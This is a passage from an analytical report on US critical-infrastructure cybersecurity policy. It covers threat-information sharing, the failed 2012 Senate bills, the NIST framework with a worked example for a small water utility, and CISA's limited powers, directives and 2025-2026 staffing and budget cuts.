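None of these figures measures how many attacks the feed stopped. The closest evidence is about the quality of the information, and it is discouraging. The Homeland Security inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2022) found that CISA had added participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress in improving the information. The Commerce Department later complained that many indicators came without enough context to tell whether they were still relevant. CyberScoop reports that many industry groups consider the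 feed less important than the law's legal protections.

Official reviews of the law are more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that actions under it had "positively contributed" to sharing, and noted that before 2015 organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share. But most of its evidence shows that agencies wrote the required procedures and built the required tools. The inspectors general rated most agencies' sharing as timely, but they counted information as timely if it arrived in real time or as quickly as was "operationally possible", a standard that a slow agency can meet.

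More than a decade after the law passed, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists insufficient data sharing among the key challenges that several experts identified for defenders who use AI. Its 16 policy options include better sharing of threat information. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also linked uncertainty over liability to companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools.

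### Why companies hold back and good information arrives late

Free riding would be a problem even if the law were perfect. Suppose ten operators each discover one useful indicator a year. Sharing it costs the finder 30 in staff time and legal risk and saves each of the other nine operators 10. If everyone shares, each operator pays 30 and receives 90, a gain of 60. But an operator that keeps quiet while the others share gains the full 90, so each does best by staying silent, and if all of them do, nobody gains anything. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with the added difficulty that an ISAC usually cannot tell when a member has found something and said nothing, whereas an inspector can see that a company has no firewall. Legal protection reduces the finder's cost of sharing, but it doesn't give the finder any of the 90 that its indicator saves the other operators.

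Automated sharing is a partial remedy. The Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program places devices at the edges of participating companies' networks to collect and share threat indicators. Joining is voluntary, but after that, sharing doesn't depend on a busy analyst deciding to write a report each time.

Too much data can be as unhelpful as too little. The Energy Department reported that industry partners were tired of the number of indicators they received. The Justice Department found that larger volumes take more labor to organize before anyone can use them. A small utility has nobody to do that work. If it loads every indicator automatically, it may block a harmless address that its customers use.

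Secrecy also delays sharing. Intelligence agencies classify threat reports to protect their sources, such as intercepted messages. Commerce and Justice told the inspectors general that they had no way to move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified systems they needed to protect. Treasury said that when other agencies declassified information, they often removed the context needed to understand it. Homeland Security approved 396 security clearances for private-sector partners in 2024, up from 256 the year before. But an employee with a clearance still cannot enter a classified network address into the company's firewall. CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024 because it had decided that the assumed benefits did not justify the cost of the technology and staff.

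Justice Department officials said that some companies still expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring regulatory trouble, and that some still worry about antitrust, even though the 2015 law was meant to ease both fears. These companies may not know the law or may not trust it to last. They may also understand that its protection is limited. A company that shares an indicator often reveals that it has had a break-in, and a regulator who learns of the break-in some other way can still investigate.

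Some attacks leave few indicators to share. Volt Typhoon used so little malware that a list of malicious files would have done little against it. Defenders needed a description of how the intruders behaved, such as which administrative commands they ran and in what order. Because people have to write and read these descriptions, they are slower than an automated feed and harder for a small operator to use.

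### Two cases in which sharing worked

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered intruders in its own network and traced them to a corrupted update of Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds. On 13 December FireEye published a description of the attack, with indicators that other victims could use to look for the same intruders. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions the same day. The intruders had been distributing the corrupted updates since the spring, so the disclosure came far too late to prevent the break-ins, but it ended a spying campaign that no government agency had detected. Unlike a water utility, FireEye had unusually good analysts and, as a security company, could gain some reputation by explaining its own breach.

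A year later, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in much commercial software. Many operators did not know which of their products contained it, and no single vendor could tell them. CISA used the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to exchange findings with major technology companies and published a running list of affected products. The companies had little reason to withhold information because the flaw was already public, so admitting to it carried less stigma, and a vendor that stayed silent would have faced calls from every customer.

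## Setting security standards: the defeat of the 2012 bill and the voluntary framework

Operators need some basic protections before shared information can help them. A utility that keeps no records of its network traffic, for example, can do little with an alert about a malicious address. Security standards set out what protections operators should have. In 2012 the Senate debated whether to make such standards binding for the most important infrastructure, but it passed no bill, and the government wrote a voluntary framework instead.

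### Two bills with the same title

Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the sponsors of both versions of the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). The February version, S. 2105, contained binding requirements. After months of objections from business, the sponsors introduced S. 3414 in July, which replaced those requirements with voluntary practices.

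| | S. 2105 (February) | S. 3414 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A National Cybersecurity Council of several departments, chaired by the Secretary |
| What it covers | Individual systems that the Secretary designates | Categories of infrastructure that the Council identifies, effective 60 days after it notifies Congress |
| Who writes the standards | The Secretary, using industry proposals and existing practices where they are adequate | Each sector's industry council, though the National Council can amend or add to its proposals |
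| Must owners comply? | Yes | No, but they can apply for certification |
| Proof | A written certification or an outside assessment every year | For owners who apply, a certification under penalty of perjury or an outside assessment |
| Failure to comply | Civil penalties if the owner does not fix the violation in time | Loss of certification |
| Reward | No punitive damages after an attack | The same, plus faster security clearances and priority for technical help |

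Both bills were meant for potential catastrophes, such as an attack that could cause mass casualties or cripple a financial market. The February bill specified "an extraordinary number of fatalities". The July bill dropped those words, which slightly lowered the threshold for coverage, but it also removed most of the duties. Neither bill allowed the government to designate a commercial software product as critical. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing* that the government could still designate a system that used the product. A power company could therefore have duties when the maker of its control software had none.

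The July bill was not entirely voluntary. Owners of the infrastructure that the Council identified would have had to report significant incidents. Regulators could also have used their existing powers to make the Council's practices binding. A regulator that had not done so within a year would have had to explain to Congress why.

### The votes

On 26 July 2012, the Senate voted 84 to 11 to end debate on whether to take up the July bill. Ending debate on the bill itself also needed 60 votes, and on 2 August that motion got only 52, with 46 against, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012). Five Republicans voted for it. Six members of the Democratic caucus voted against it, including the majority leader, Harry Reid. He supported the bill, but a senator on the losing side cannot ask for a second vote, so he voted no and immediately asked for one. Even with his vote and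 those of the two absent Republicans, the motion would have had only 55. It failed again on 14 November, with 51 votes for and 47 against, according to the U.S. Senate's table of cloture motions.

### The objections and the replies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the bill could make companies less secure. Its chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, told senators that the bill would shift companies' resources from effective security to "meeting government mandates", according to Dark Reading's *While federal officials plea for legislation, Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind*. Senator John McCain had made a similar complaint about the February bill, according to Urgent Communications' *GOP members reject Cybersecurity Act, propose alternative (with related video)*. He predicted that unelected officials would write prescriptive rules and that companies would spend money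 on compliance that they should spend on security.

This is a serious objection because officials can check paperwork more easily than they can check security. If one of a utility's two security engineers spends half the year documenting controls for an inspector, the utility loses a quarter of the time it could spend looking for intruders. A quiet intruder like Volt Typhoon could remain in a network even if all its paperwork is in order.

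The Chamber also opposed the voluntary July bill. The best argument against it was that the practices might not stay voluntary. A power company, for example, already had a regulator, and Congress would ask that regulator why it had not made the practices binding. The Council could also rewrite whatever the industry proposed. *Working toward effective cybersecurity* (2012), from Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also raised concerns about the bill but acknowledged that it created no new regulatory authorities.

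The sponsors replied that they had already given up the part business disliked most. Lieberman told the Senate that they were now offering "carrots and not sticks" (Congressional Record, 31 July 2012). In a letter to the Chamber, the sponsors said they had adopted a voluntary approach after extensive discussions with it and were "baffled" by its continued opposition (Next TV's *Rockefeller 'Baffled' by Chamber Opposition to Cybersecurity Bill*). The Chamber preferred a Republican alternative, the SECURE IT Act.

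Security officials mostly argued that the danger was urgent. In a letter that Reid read into the Congressional Record (2012), General Keith Alexander, who led both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, wrote that the country could not delay any longer. Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had responded more directly to the complaint about regulation in February, when she called the first version a security bill and not a regulatory one (Government Technology's *Senators Clash Over Cybersecurity Legislation*). Her description is hard to accept, since the February bill required her to issue regulations and provided for civil penalties.

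McCain's description of the rules as prescriptive isn't accurate either. The February bill let owners choose their own security measures and barred officials from requiring particular products. It also exempted any system whose owner could show that it was already secure enough. The Chamber's worry about paperwork is still valid, because owners who choose their own measures must still convince somebody that those measures are sufficient, and a cautious owner will produce a lot of paperwork to do so.

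### Why there was no compromise

The day after the August vote, Stewart Baker, a lawyer who had been a senior homeland security official under President George W. Bush, gave his explanation for the bill's failure in *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?* (2012). In his view, both parties' leaders and the White House had endorsed roughly two-thirds of the bill's basic ideas. He blamed two lobbies and two politicians for its defeat.

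Baker wrote that the Chamber accepted each concession, kept campaigning, and threatened to count the vote against senators in its ratings. Privacy groups' attacks on the information-sharing provisions made it harder to pass those alone and leave the standards for later. McCain rallied the opposition but could not or would not deliver a compromise. President Obama had threatened to veto the House's information-sharing bill, partly because the White House wanted privacy reviewed by a board that had gone without members for nearly all of his first term. Baker thought the veto threat led senators to treat cybersecurity as an ordinary election-year partisan fight.

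Congress passed the information-sharing provisions on their own in 2015, which supports part of this account, since it suggests there was probably a majority for a smaller bill. The 2015 vote doesn't show that senators would have accepted the security standards under calmer conditions, because the Chamber of Commerce had rejected even voluntary standards that a government council could revise.

### How an executive order produced the framework

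On 12 February 2013, Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which relied on powers he could use without Congress. The order required agencies to share more threat information and to identify infrastructure where an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. It also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) one year to produce a cybersecurity framework based on existing industry standards.

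NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, cannot fine utilities, so companies could describe their weaknesses to it with less fear. It asked for written comments, held five workshops, and published a draft of the framework in October 2013. It released version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

The order could still have led to binding rules. Agencies that regulated infrastructure security had to compare their requirements with the framework and propose action if the requirements fell short. In May 2014 the White House announced that the agencies had found existing rules sufficient when combined with voluntary cooperation.

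Congress wrote NIST's work on voluntary standards into law in December 2014. The law bars agencies from regulating a company using information it gave NIST during that work. The Chamber had backed an earlier version of the bill, and Josten (2013) praised its "very sensible and nonregulatory provisions" in a letter to the sponsors. The Chamber therefore seems to have objected in 2012 mainly to government power over the standards, and much less to the standards themselves.

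### A small water utility uses the framework

NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. It lists 106 security outcomes under six functions. Each outcome describes a result, such as keeping tested backups, and leaves the method to the organization. NIST added the Govern function in this version and extended the framework from critical infrastructure to organizations of every kind.

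A hypothetical water utility serves 3,000 people, too few for the federal rule that makes larger water systems assess their risks. One computer controls its pumps and chlorine dosing. An outside contractor logs in remotely to maintain that computer, using the same password as the staff. The utility's manager starts by writing a current profile, which describes the outcomes the utility achieves now, and a target profile of those it wants to achieve. The table gives one simplified outcome for each function.

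| Function | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: decide who is responsible and how much risk to accept | Nobody is responsible for security | The manager is responsible and reports to the board twice a year |
| Identify: know the equipment and its risks | A list of office computers but not pump controllers | A complete list, updated after every change |
| Protect: limit access and damage | One shared password; office and pump networks connected | Separate accounts with a second login step; separate networks |
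| Detect: notice an intrusion | Nobody reads the login records | A monitoring company checks them for suspicious activity |
| Respond: contain an attack | No written plan | A short plan, including how to run the pumps by hand |
| Recover: restore normal service | Backups on the same network, never tested | Offline backups that staff test every quarter |

The framework also has four tiers that describe how an organization manages its risk: partial, risk informed, repeatable and adaptive. The utility is at the partial tier because it deals with problems only as they arise. It will reach the risk-informed tier when its managers approve security practices and base their priorities on risk, even if staff don't yet follow the practices consistently. The repeatable tier requires formal policies that the organization updates regularly. At the adaptive tier, an organization also changes its practices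 in response to experience and new threats. Reaching a higher tier doesn't guarantee that the utility's pumps will be safer, and the utility need not aim for the top tier.

Next the manager compares the two profiles and ranks the gaps. The framework lets users choose how to rank them, so the manager estimates what each improvement would cost over three years and how much it would reduce the utility's expected losses in that time.

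| Improvement | Cost | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts with a second login step | $1,500 | $12,000 | $8.00 |
| Offline, tested backups | $2,000 | $8,000 | $4.00 |
| A responsible manager and a response plan | $1,500 | $4,500 | $3.00 |
| A complete equipment list | $3,000 | $6,000 | $2.00 |
| Separate office and pump networks | $15,000 | $18,000 | $1.20 |
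| Outside monitoring of logins | $12,000 | $7,000 | $0.58 |

With $8,000 to spend, the utility can afford the first four improvements, which together prevent $30,500 of expected loss. Separating the networks would also pay for itself, but the utility would need another $15,000. In practice the savings overlap, because better passwords leave fewer intrusions for the monitoring company to catch, so the manager should recalculate after each purchase.

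Monitoring costs the utility $5,000 more than it saves, so a careful manager would reject it, even if it would also spare residents and local businesses $10,000 of expected harm. The framework helps the manager find the gap, but it doesn't fund closing it or penalize the utility for leaving it open.

### A shorter list from CISA

A list of 106 outcomes is a lot for a utility with six employees, and many of the outcomes are too general to act on directly. In 2021 President Biden ordered a set of baseline goals for all sectors, and CISA published its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals in October 2022. CISA rates the 38 goals in the 2023 edition by cost, complexity and impact, so a small operator can begin with the cheap and effective ones.

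The goals are more specific than the framework. The framework calls for managing users' credentials, for example, while the 2023 goals recommend passwords of at least 15 characters. Other goals are to change default passwords and to separate operational technology from office networks. In December 2025 CISA reorganized the goals to match version 2.0 of the framework and added goals on governance.

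An inspector could check in minutes whether a utility requires 15-character passwords, but would need judgment to decide whether it manages credentials well. Specific goals also go out of date sooner, so CISA has to keep revising them. The agency has no general power to enforce them, and a utility may ignore them just as it may ignore the framework.

### Who adopted the framework, and whether it helped

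Tenable, which sells security software, surveyed 338 American security and IT staff in 2016. It found that 84 percent of their organizations used some security framework and 29 percent used NIST's. Half the respondents said the investment required was an obstacle. Twenty-nine percent is substantial for a two-year-old voluntary document, but the survey covered businesses in general and is weak evidence about small utilities.

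Adoption also has no clear definition. NIST does not certify users, so two companies could both report using the framework even if one rebuilt its security program around it and the other only read it and decided that its existing practices were good enough.

The Government Accountability Office has reviewed adoption of the framework several times. In 2018 it reported that smaller organizations often lacked the money or skilled staff to use the framework. By 2022, the lead agencies of only three of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors had determined how widely their sectors had adopted it. Four more had taken initial steps, and nine had not begun. Even counting the companies that used the framework was difficult, because the agencies could not require companies to tell them.

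The best evidence of improvement in that 2022 review came from the water sector. The Environmental Protection Agency had given technical help to 146 utilities that asked for it, and their use of recommended controls rose by about 32 percent. This suggests that advice works when somebody visits and helps apply it. But utilities that ask for help are probably more willing to change than those that don't, and the agency measured the use of controls, not whether they prevented attacks.

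CISA's evidence on its performance goals has the same weakness. In January 2025 the agency reported progress among 7,791 infrastructure organizations that had enrolled in its free vulnerability scanning. A scan from the internet can show that an operator has left a flawed server exposed, but not whether the operator's staff could run the plant by hand.

Counting breaches would not measure the framework's effect either. A utility might report none because its defenses are good, because nobody attacked it, or because it has not detected an intruder. Researchers would need to compare similar operators that did and did not use the framework, with reliable records of attacks on both groups. No agency has collected such data across the sectors, so nobody can say how much the framework has improved security.

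### What the voluntary approach gained and lost

The framework is available to far more organizations than either Senate bill would have covered. The February bill's binding duties would have applied only to systems whose failure could be catastrophic, which would have left out the 3,000-person water utility and nearly every other small operator. Those operators can download the framework for free, as can organizations outside critical infrastructure.

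The framework also spread abroad, because foreign governments could adopt it without adopting American law. Italy based a national framework on it in 2015, and the international standards body ISO later published guidance built around its original five functions. Suppliers and customers in different countries can use the same terms to discuss their security. NIST could add the Govern function without waiting for Congress, and the framework has outlasted several changes of president. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

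Some of the lost incentives returned through state law. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense against certain data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognized framework. Connecticut's 2021 law protects such companies from punitive damages, as both Senate bills would have done. These laws reward a company for having a security program, but a court examines the program only if a breach leads to a lawsuit.

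The biggest loss was in the infrastructure the February bill was written for. The bill would have made owners prove every year that they met its requirements, and those that left violations unfixed would have faced penalties. Under the framework, the owner of a vital substation can fall short of its target profile in the same way for ten years, and officials may not know unless a sector regulator has its own rules.

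The voluntary framework could have included verification, as the July bill did. Under the bill, an owner could refuse to take part, but one that wanted certification had to swear that it met the standards or submit to an assessment. The Council could inspect a certified owner that it suspected of falling short. It would also have hired the outside assessors itself, whereas vendors under the Common Criteria picked their own testing laboratories. Adding such a system to the framework might have reduced the number of users, because some companies would have stayed away to avoid the scrutiny. But a customer or an insurer could have told a certified utility from one that merely said it followed the standards.

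## Running a lead agency that cannot regulate

CISA coordinates the protection of all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors but can give orders to very few of the companies in them. If the owner of a vital substation ignores the voluntary framework, CISA can offer help and repeat its warnings. Its influence therefore depends on companies' trust and on funding from Congress, and it has lost some of both since early 2025.

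### What the 2018 act gave and withheld

Congress created CISA in November 2018 through the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, which renamed an existing office of the Department of Homeland Security and gave it a director who reports to the department's Secretary. The director coordinates the national effort to protect infrastructure and gives operators analysis and technical help "upon request". The Secretary can assess weaknesses, recommend protective measures and ask companies for information. Neither official's duties include making companies fix problems, except under a program for chemical plants. The act left other agencies' powers untouched, so CISA cannot overrule a sector's regulator.

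CISA has much more power over the government's own computers. The director carries out the Secretary's responsibility for securing federal systems, which includes issuing binding operational directives that civilian agencies must follow. CISA can also issue emergency directives, as it did in 2020 when it told agencies to disconnect SolarWinds software. Neither kind of directive covers military or intelligence systems.

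| Tool | Whom it reaches | What CISA can require | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational or emergency directive | Civilian federal agencies | Repairs, reports, disconnecting equipment | Pressure from CISA and the White House, but no fine |
| Services and advice | Operators that want them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Administrative subpoena | Mainly internet providers | The identity of a vulnerable system's owner | A court can enforce the subpoena, but the owner can ignore the warning |
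| Chemical-site program, until July 2023 | High-risk chemical plants | A security plan and inspections | Fines or an order to stop operating |

### Two compulsory tools

CISA's analysts can scan the internet and find, for example, a pump controller that anyone can reach without a password. The scan shows the controller's internet address but often doesn't identify its owner. The internet provider knows who the customer is, but federal privacy law generally bars it from telling the government without a subpoena or similar legal demand, as CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) explains. The defense authorization act for 2021 let CISA issue such subpoenas itself.

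CISA's subpoena power covers only systems commonly used in critical infrastructure and excludes home computers and phones, according to CISA's *Subpoena Process*. SC Media's *Easterly details how CISA has used its subpoena power* reports that CISA had issued about 35 subpoenas when its director, Jen Easterly, first gave Congress a count. Once CISA has the owner's name, it can only send a warning. *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena*, its guidance for companies that receive a warning, encourages them to fix the problem "but does not require them to do so".

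The chemical-site program was CISA's one real experience as a regulator of private companies. A plant that held enough of a listed dangerous chemical had to report it. CISA sorted the riskiest plants into four tiers, approved each plant's security plan and sent inspectors to check that the plant followed it. This ended when Congress let the program's legal authority lapse in July 2023. CISA kept much of the staff in case Congress revived the program, but the president's budget request for 2027 would end it and cut more than 200 positions tied to inspections and oversight, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026). If those cuts took effect and Congress then restored the authority, CISA would have to rebuild its inspection force.

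### One list of flaws, binding on agencies and advisory for companies

Researchers disclose tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a year, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. In 2021 CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used. An accompanying directive required civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline and report their progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive included no penalties for agencies that missed the deadlines.

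On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a new directive that combines this one with an older order on internet-facing systems. Agencies must now ask four questions about a flaw:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

CyberScoop reports that in the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already used it. Agencies get more time to fix less dangerous flaws. They must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. The directive leaves a gap when attackers are using a flaw that CISA has not yet listed, or one that has no patch.

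Suppose a federal agency and a power company use the same remote-login product, and CISA adds a severe flaw in it to the catalog. Both learn of the flaw at the same time, but the agency must install the patch within three days, while the power company only gets a recommendation. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said CISA "strongly encourages all partners" to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy. The company might have a good reason to wait, such as having to stop a generator to install the patch, but CISA cannot make it explain the delay, even if the reason is a bad one.

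The catalog appears to influence companies but leave many of them slow to fix flaws. Bitsight, which rates organizations' security by scanning them from the internet, reported in 2024 that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw in the catalog and 621 days to fix other flaws. Federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than other organizations. The catalog is only part of the reason for the faster repairs, because a flaw that attackers are using also attracts news coverage and urgent notices from the manufacturer. Organizations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38 percent they fixed the year before, according to Tenable, which cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

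Some companies will have to follow similar rules because they sell to the government. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for agencies, announced that it will require providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A cloud company that patches faster for its federal customers will often do the same for a utility on the same system. But this requirement puts no pressure on a water company that sells nothing to the government.

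### Does it help that CISA cannot punish?

An operator that has just found an intruder needs help before it knows whether it has broken any rules. If it calls a regulator, its lawyers will want to review every sentence, but its engineers can describe the problem frankly to CISA, which can then warn other operators in time. On this argument, giving CISA the power to fine companies would deprive it of the information it needs most. Even CISA's subpoena power fits the argument, since a company that CISA contacts risks nothing by asking for help.

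The argument assumes that companies mainly fear punishment by the agency they talk to, but election technology companies seem to have other fears. Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* reports that three of them told the news service Votebeat they had pulled back from sharing sensitive information with CISA, although CISA could not fine them. Some feared that data about their weaknesses could leak or be used against them in a more politicized environment. Three companies from one unusually political industry are a small sample, but they show that a lack of regulatory power is not enough to make an agency trustworthy.

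The counterargument is that an agency without legal power over companies has little left when its relationships or budget fail. During a government shutdown, a pipeline company must still follow a federal directive even if the inspectors are at home, but CISA's help stops when its staff stop working. Binding powers can also end, as the chemical program shows, but ending them usually takes an act of Congress or a formal rule change, while a department can end a free service with a memo.

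A government can assign regulation and assistance to different agencies. In the pipeline sector, the Transportation Security Administration issues the orders, and CISA can help companies carry them out. This lets the government enforce rules while companies still have a separate agency to ask for help, but it works only in sectors that have a regulator. CISA's role will also change when it finishes the incident-reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022, which will require many operators to report serious attacks to it.

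### Elections, online speech and the firing of Christopher Krebs

Christopher Krebs, CISA's first director, publicly rejected claims that Democrats had stolen the 2020 presidential election. CISA also published a joint statement in which officials and voting companies in the election partnership called the election the most secure in American history. President Trump fired Krebs on 17 November 2020. The Axios article *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* cites a source familiar with Trump's thinking who said the president still associates CISA with "over-the-top claims" about that election. "Most secure" is hard to prove, but recounts and court cases have supported the statement's narrower claim that there was no evidence of any voting system changing votes.

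Trump and his allies also accuse CISA of suppressing speech. During the 2020 campaign, while Krebs was director, state and local officials reported false posts about voting to the agency, which forwarded the reports to social media companies. The White House says CISA functioned "as a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex", according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. CISA's leaders under President Biden denied that the agency had ever censored anyone, and its defenders point out that the companies decided for themselves what to remove.

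CISA's defenders can point out that it had no power to punish a platform that ignored it. Critics reply that a message from a federal security agency can still intimidate a company, especially when other parts of the government could punish that company. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the government's conduct was lawful.

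Whatever its merits, forwarding posts was a small part of CISA's work, but the anger over it affected the whole agency. The Office of Management and Budget describes the administration's cuts as a return to CISA's "original mission of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure". Ending the election work fits that description. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2027 budget request would also shrink the agency's nationwide force of security advisers and cut training for infrastructure operators, both of which serve the infrastructure CISA is supposed to refocus on.

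### Fewer staff and no permanent director

CISA's workforce fell 33 percent, from 3,395 employees at the end of September 2024 to 2,285 at the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The table uses figures from the same report, with fiscal years beginning in October.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Enacted by Congress | Employees |
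|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not given | $2.873 billion | 3,178 at the end of the year |
| 2026 | $2.378 billion | $2.605 billion | 2,285 halfway through the year |
| 2027 | $2.487 billion | – | – |

News reports said CISA lost about 1,000 people in the first half of 2025, but the official count shows most of the decline after September, probably because many employees who accepted buyouts stopped working months before they left the payroll. CISA also reportedly reassigned some of the remaining staff to immigration agencies (Axios, *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*).

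CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Several senators blocked his nominee, Sean Plankey, in 2025. Trump nominated him again in January 2026, and Plankey withdrew that spring. Two acting directors, Madhu Gottumukkala and then Andersen, have run the agency for most of this period. An acting director can sign directives and hire staff, but companies and other agencies know that a successor could soon reverse any commitment he makes. In the spring of 2026, when the White House was preparing for AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, CISA had only a secondary role, according to two of Axios's sources.

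The agency then lost its funding over a dispute unrelated to cybersecurity. Democrats in Congress wanted changes to immigration enforcement, and the resulting deadlock left the Department of Homeland Security without regular appropriations from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* reports that Gottumukkala told a House committee before the lapse that only a third of CISA's staff would keep working and that the agency would be unable to scan proactively for vulnerabilities. These scans matter most to small operators that have nobody to look for exposed equipment.

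### How large the proposed cut is

Congress has made the cuts smaller but has not prevented them. For 2026, the president asked for $495 million less than the year before, and Congress cut $268 million. For 2027, news reports describe a proposed cut of $707 million, but a budget document gives $361 million. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the 2027 request is $386 million below the 2025 level and only $118 million below what Congress enacted for 2026.

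The SC Media article *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* suggests that the documents use different starting points because Congress had not settled the 2026 budget when officials wrote the request. Transfers may also explain the difference. Nextgov/FCW reports that the request would offset some of the cuts by moving staff and roughly $300 million to CISA from the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. If so, CISA's existing programs would be cut by considerably more than its total budget.

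The request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, about 580 more than the number of people who worked at CISA in March, when many positions were empty. This would allow the administration to hire hundreds of people while eliminating hundreds of positions, as it has set out to do.

### What partners have lost

The most concrete losses are in services. CISA stopped funding outside election security programs and halted much of its help to state and local election officials. In November 2025, for the first time in years, it did not open its election-day situation room, where officials around the country could exchange warnings. Towns lost their free membership in the Multi-State ISAC. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA also lost members of its red teams, specialists who break into a network with its owner's permission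 to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

The agency has also reportedly lost almost all the staff of the division that managed relations with outside partners. One industry source told CyberScoop that company representatives used to meet regularly with top officials and now cannot get a response. Another told Axios that companies find it harder to know with whom to share threat intelligence. These sources are anonymous, and some may have valued their lost access for lobbying as much as for security. Still, their complaints match the staffing figures, and losing contact with companies matters a great deal because the agency relies on them to volunteer information.

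CISA's own figures show that it remained active. Gottumukkala told Congress in January 2026 that the agency had supported more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents and triaged over 30,000 incidents in the previous year. These totals don't measure how quickly or how well it helped. There is also no reliable measure of how much protection CISA provided before the cuts, and Axios notes that some experts already doubted its effectiveness then. In August 2026, five House Democrats said Congress did not know enough about the changes and asked the Government Accountability Office to find out which programs the cuts had affected and how (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

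### Rehiring and the CISA 2030 strategy

By the summer of 2026 the administration had begun to reverse course. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House subcommittee in June that he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people, which would take about a year after the Senate confirmed a director (MeriTalk's *Mullin*). Hiring has started without a confirmed director. In September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance, and Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

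On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months and had waived hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. At a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA was still said to have nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Either departures had offset much of the hiring or that figure was out of date. If all 600 hires join the 2,285 employees CISA had in March and nobody else leaves, the agency will have about 2,900 people, roughly what the 2027 budget request proposes and about 500 fewer than in 2024.

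New employees will not immediately make up for the ones who left, because an adviser who has visited the same utilities for ten years knows whom to call at night and which plant still runs an obsolete controller. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has also warned that it will be hard to win people back after officials publicly criticized the agency and pushed staff out.

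The agency's October strategy, *CISA 2030*, has three parts. "Defend" covers work with government, industry and foreign partners against intruders, "Harden" directs resources to the most important infrastructure, and "Prevail" prepares the country to keep essential services running during an attack. "Prevail" relies on advisers in CISA's ten regional offices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*. The 2027 budget request, however, would reduce the number of advisers.

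CISA promised to start reviewing its core services within 60 days. Its plan for carrying out the strategy is due by about April 2027 and is to include measures of success. Two useful measures would be the share of operators that fix a dangerous flaw after CISA warns them about it, and how long they take to fix it.

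## Compelling security through sector regulators

CISA can only advise a power company to fix its servers, but the federal energy regulator can have the company fined for leaving them unprotected. The Senate declined to create a general power of this kind in 2012, but some regulators already had such power over their own sectors under older safety or reliability laws. Nuclear plants have had binding cybersecurity rules since 2009, and bank examiners have checked computer security for even longer, so American cyber defense was never wholly voluntary. Each agency can compel only what its statute allows, so the rules for electricity, pipelines and drinking water differ widely.

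### Electricity: the industry drafts and the regulator approves

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow into its lines and a software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act expressly covers protection against cybersecurity incidents.

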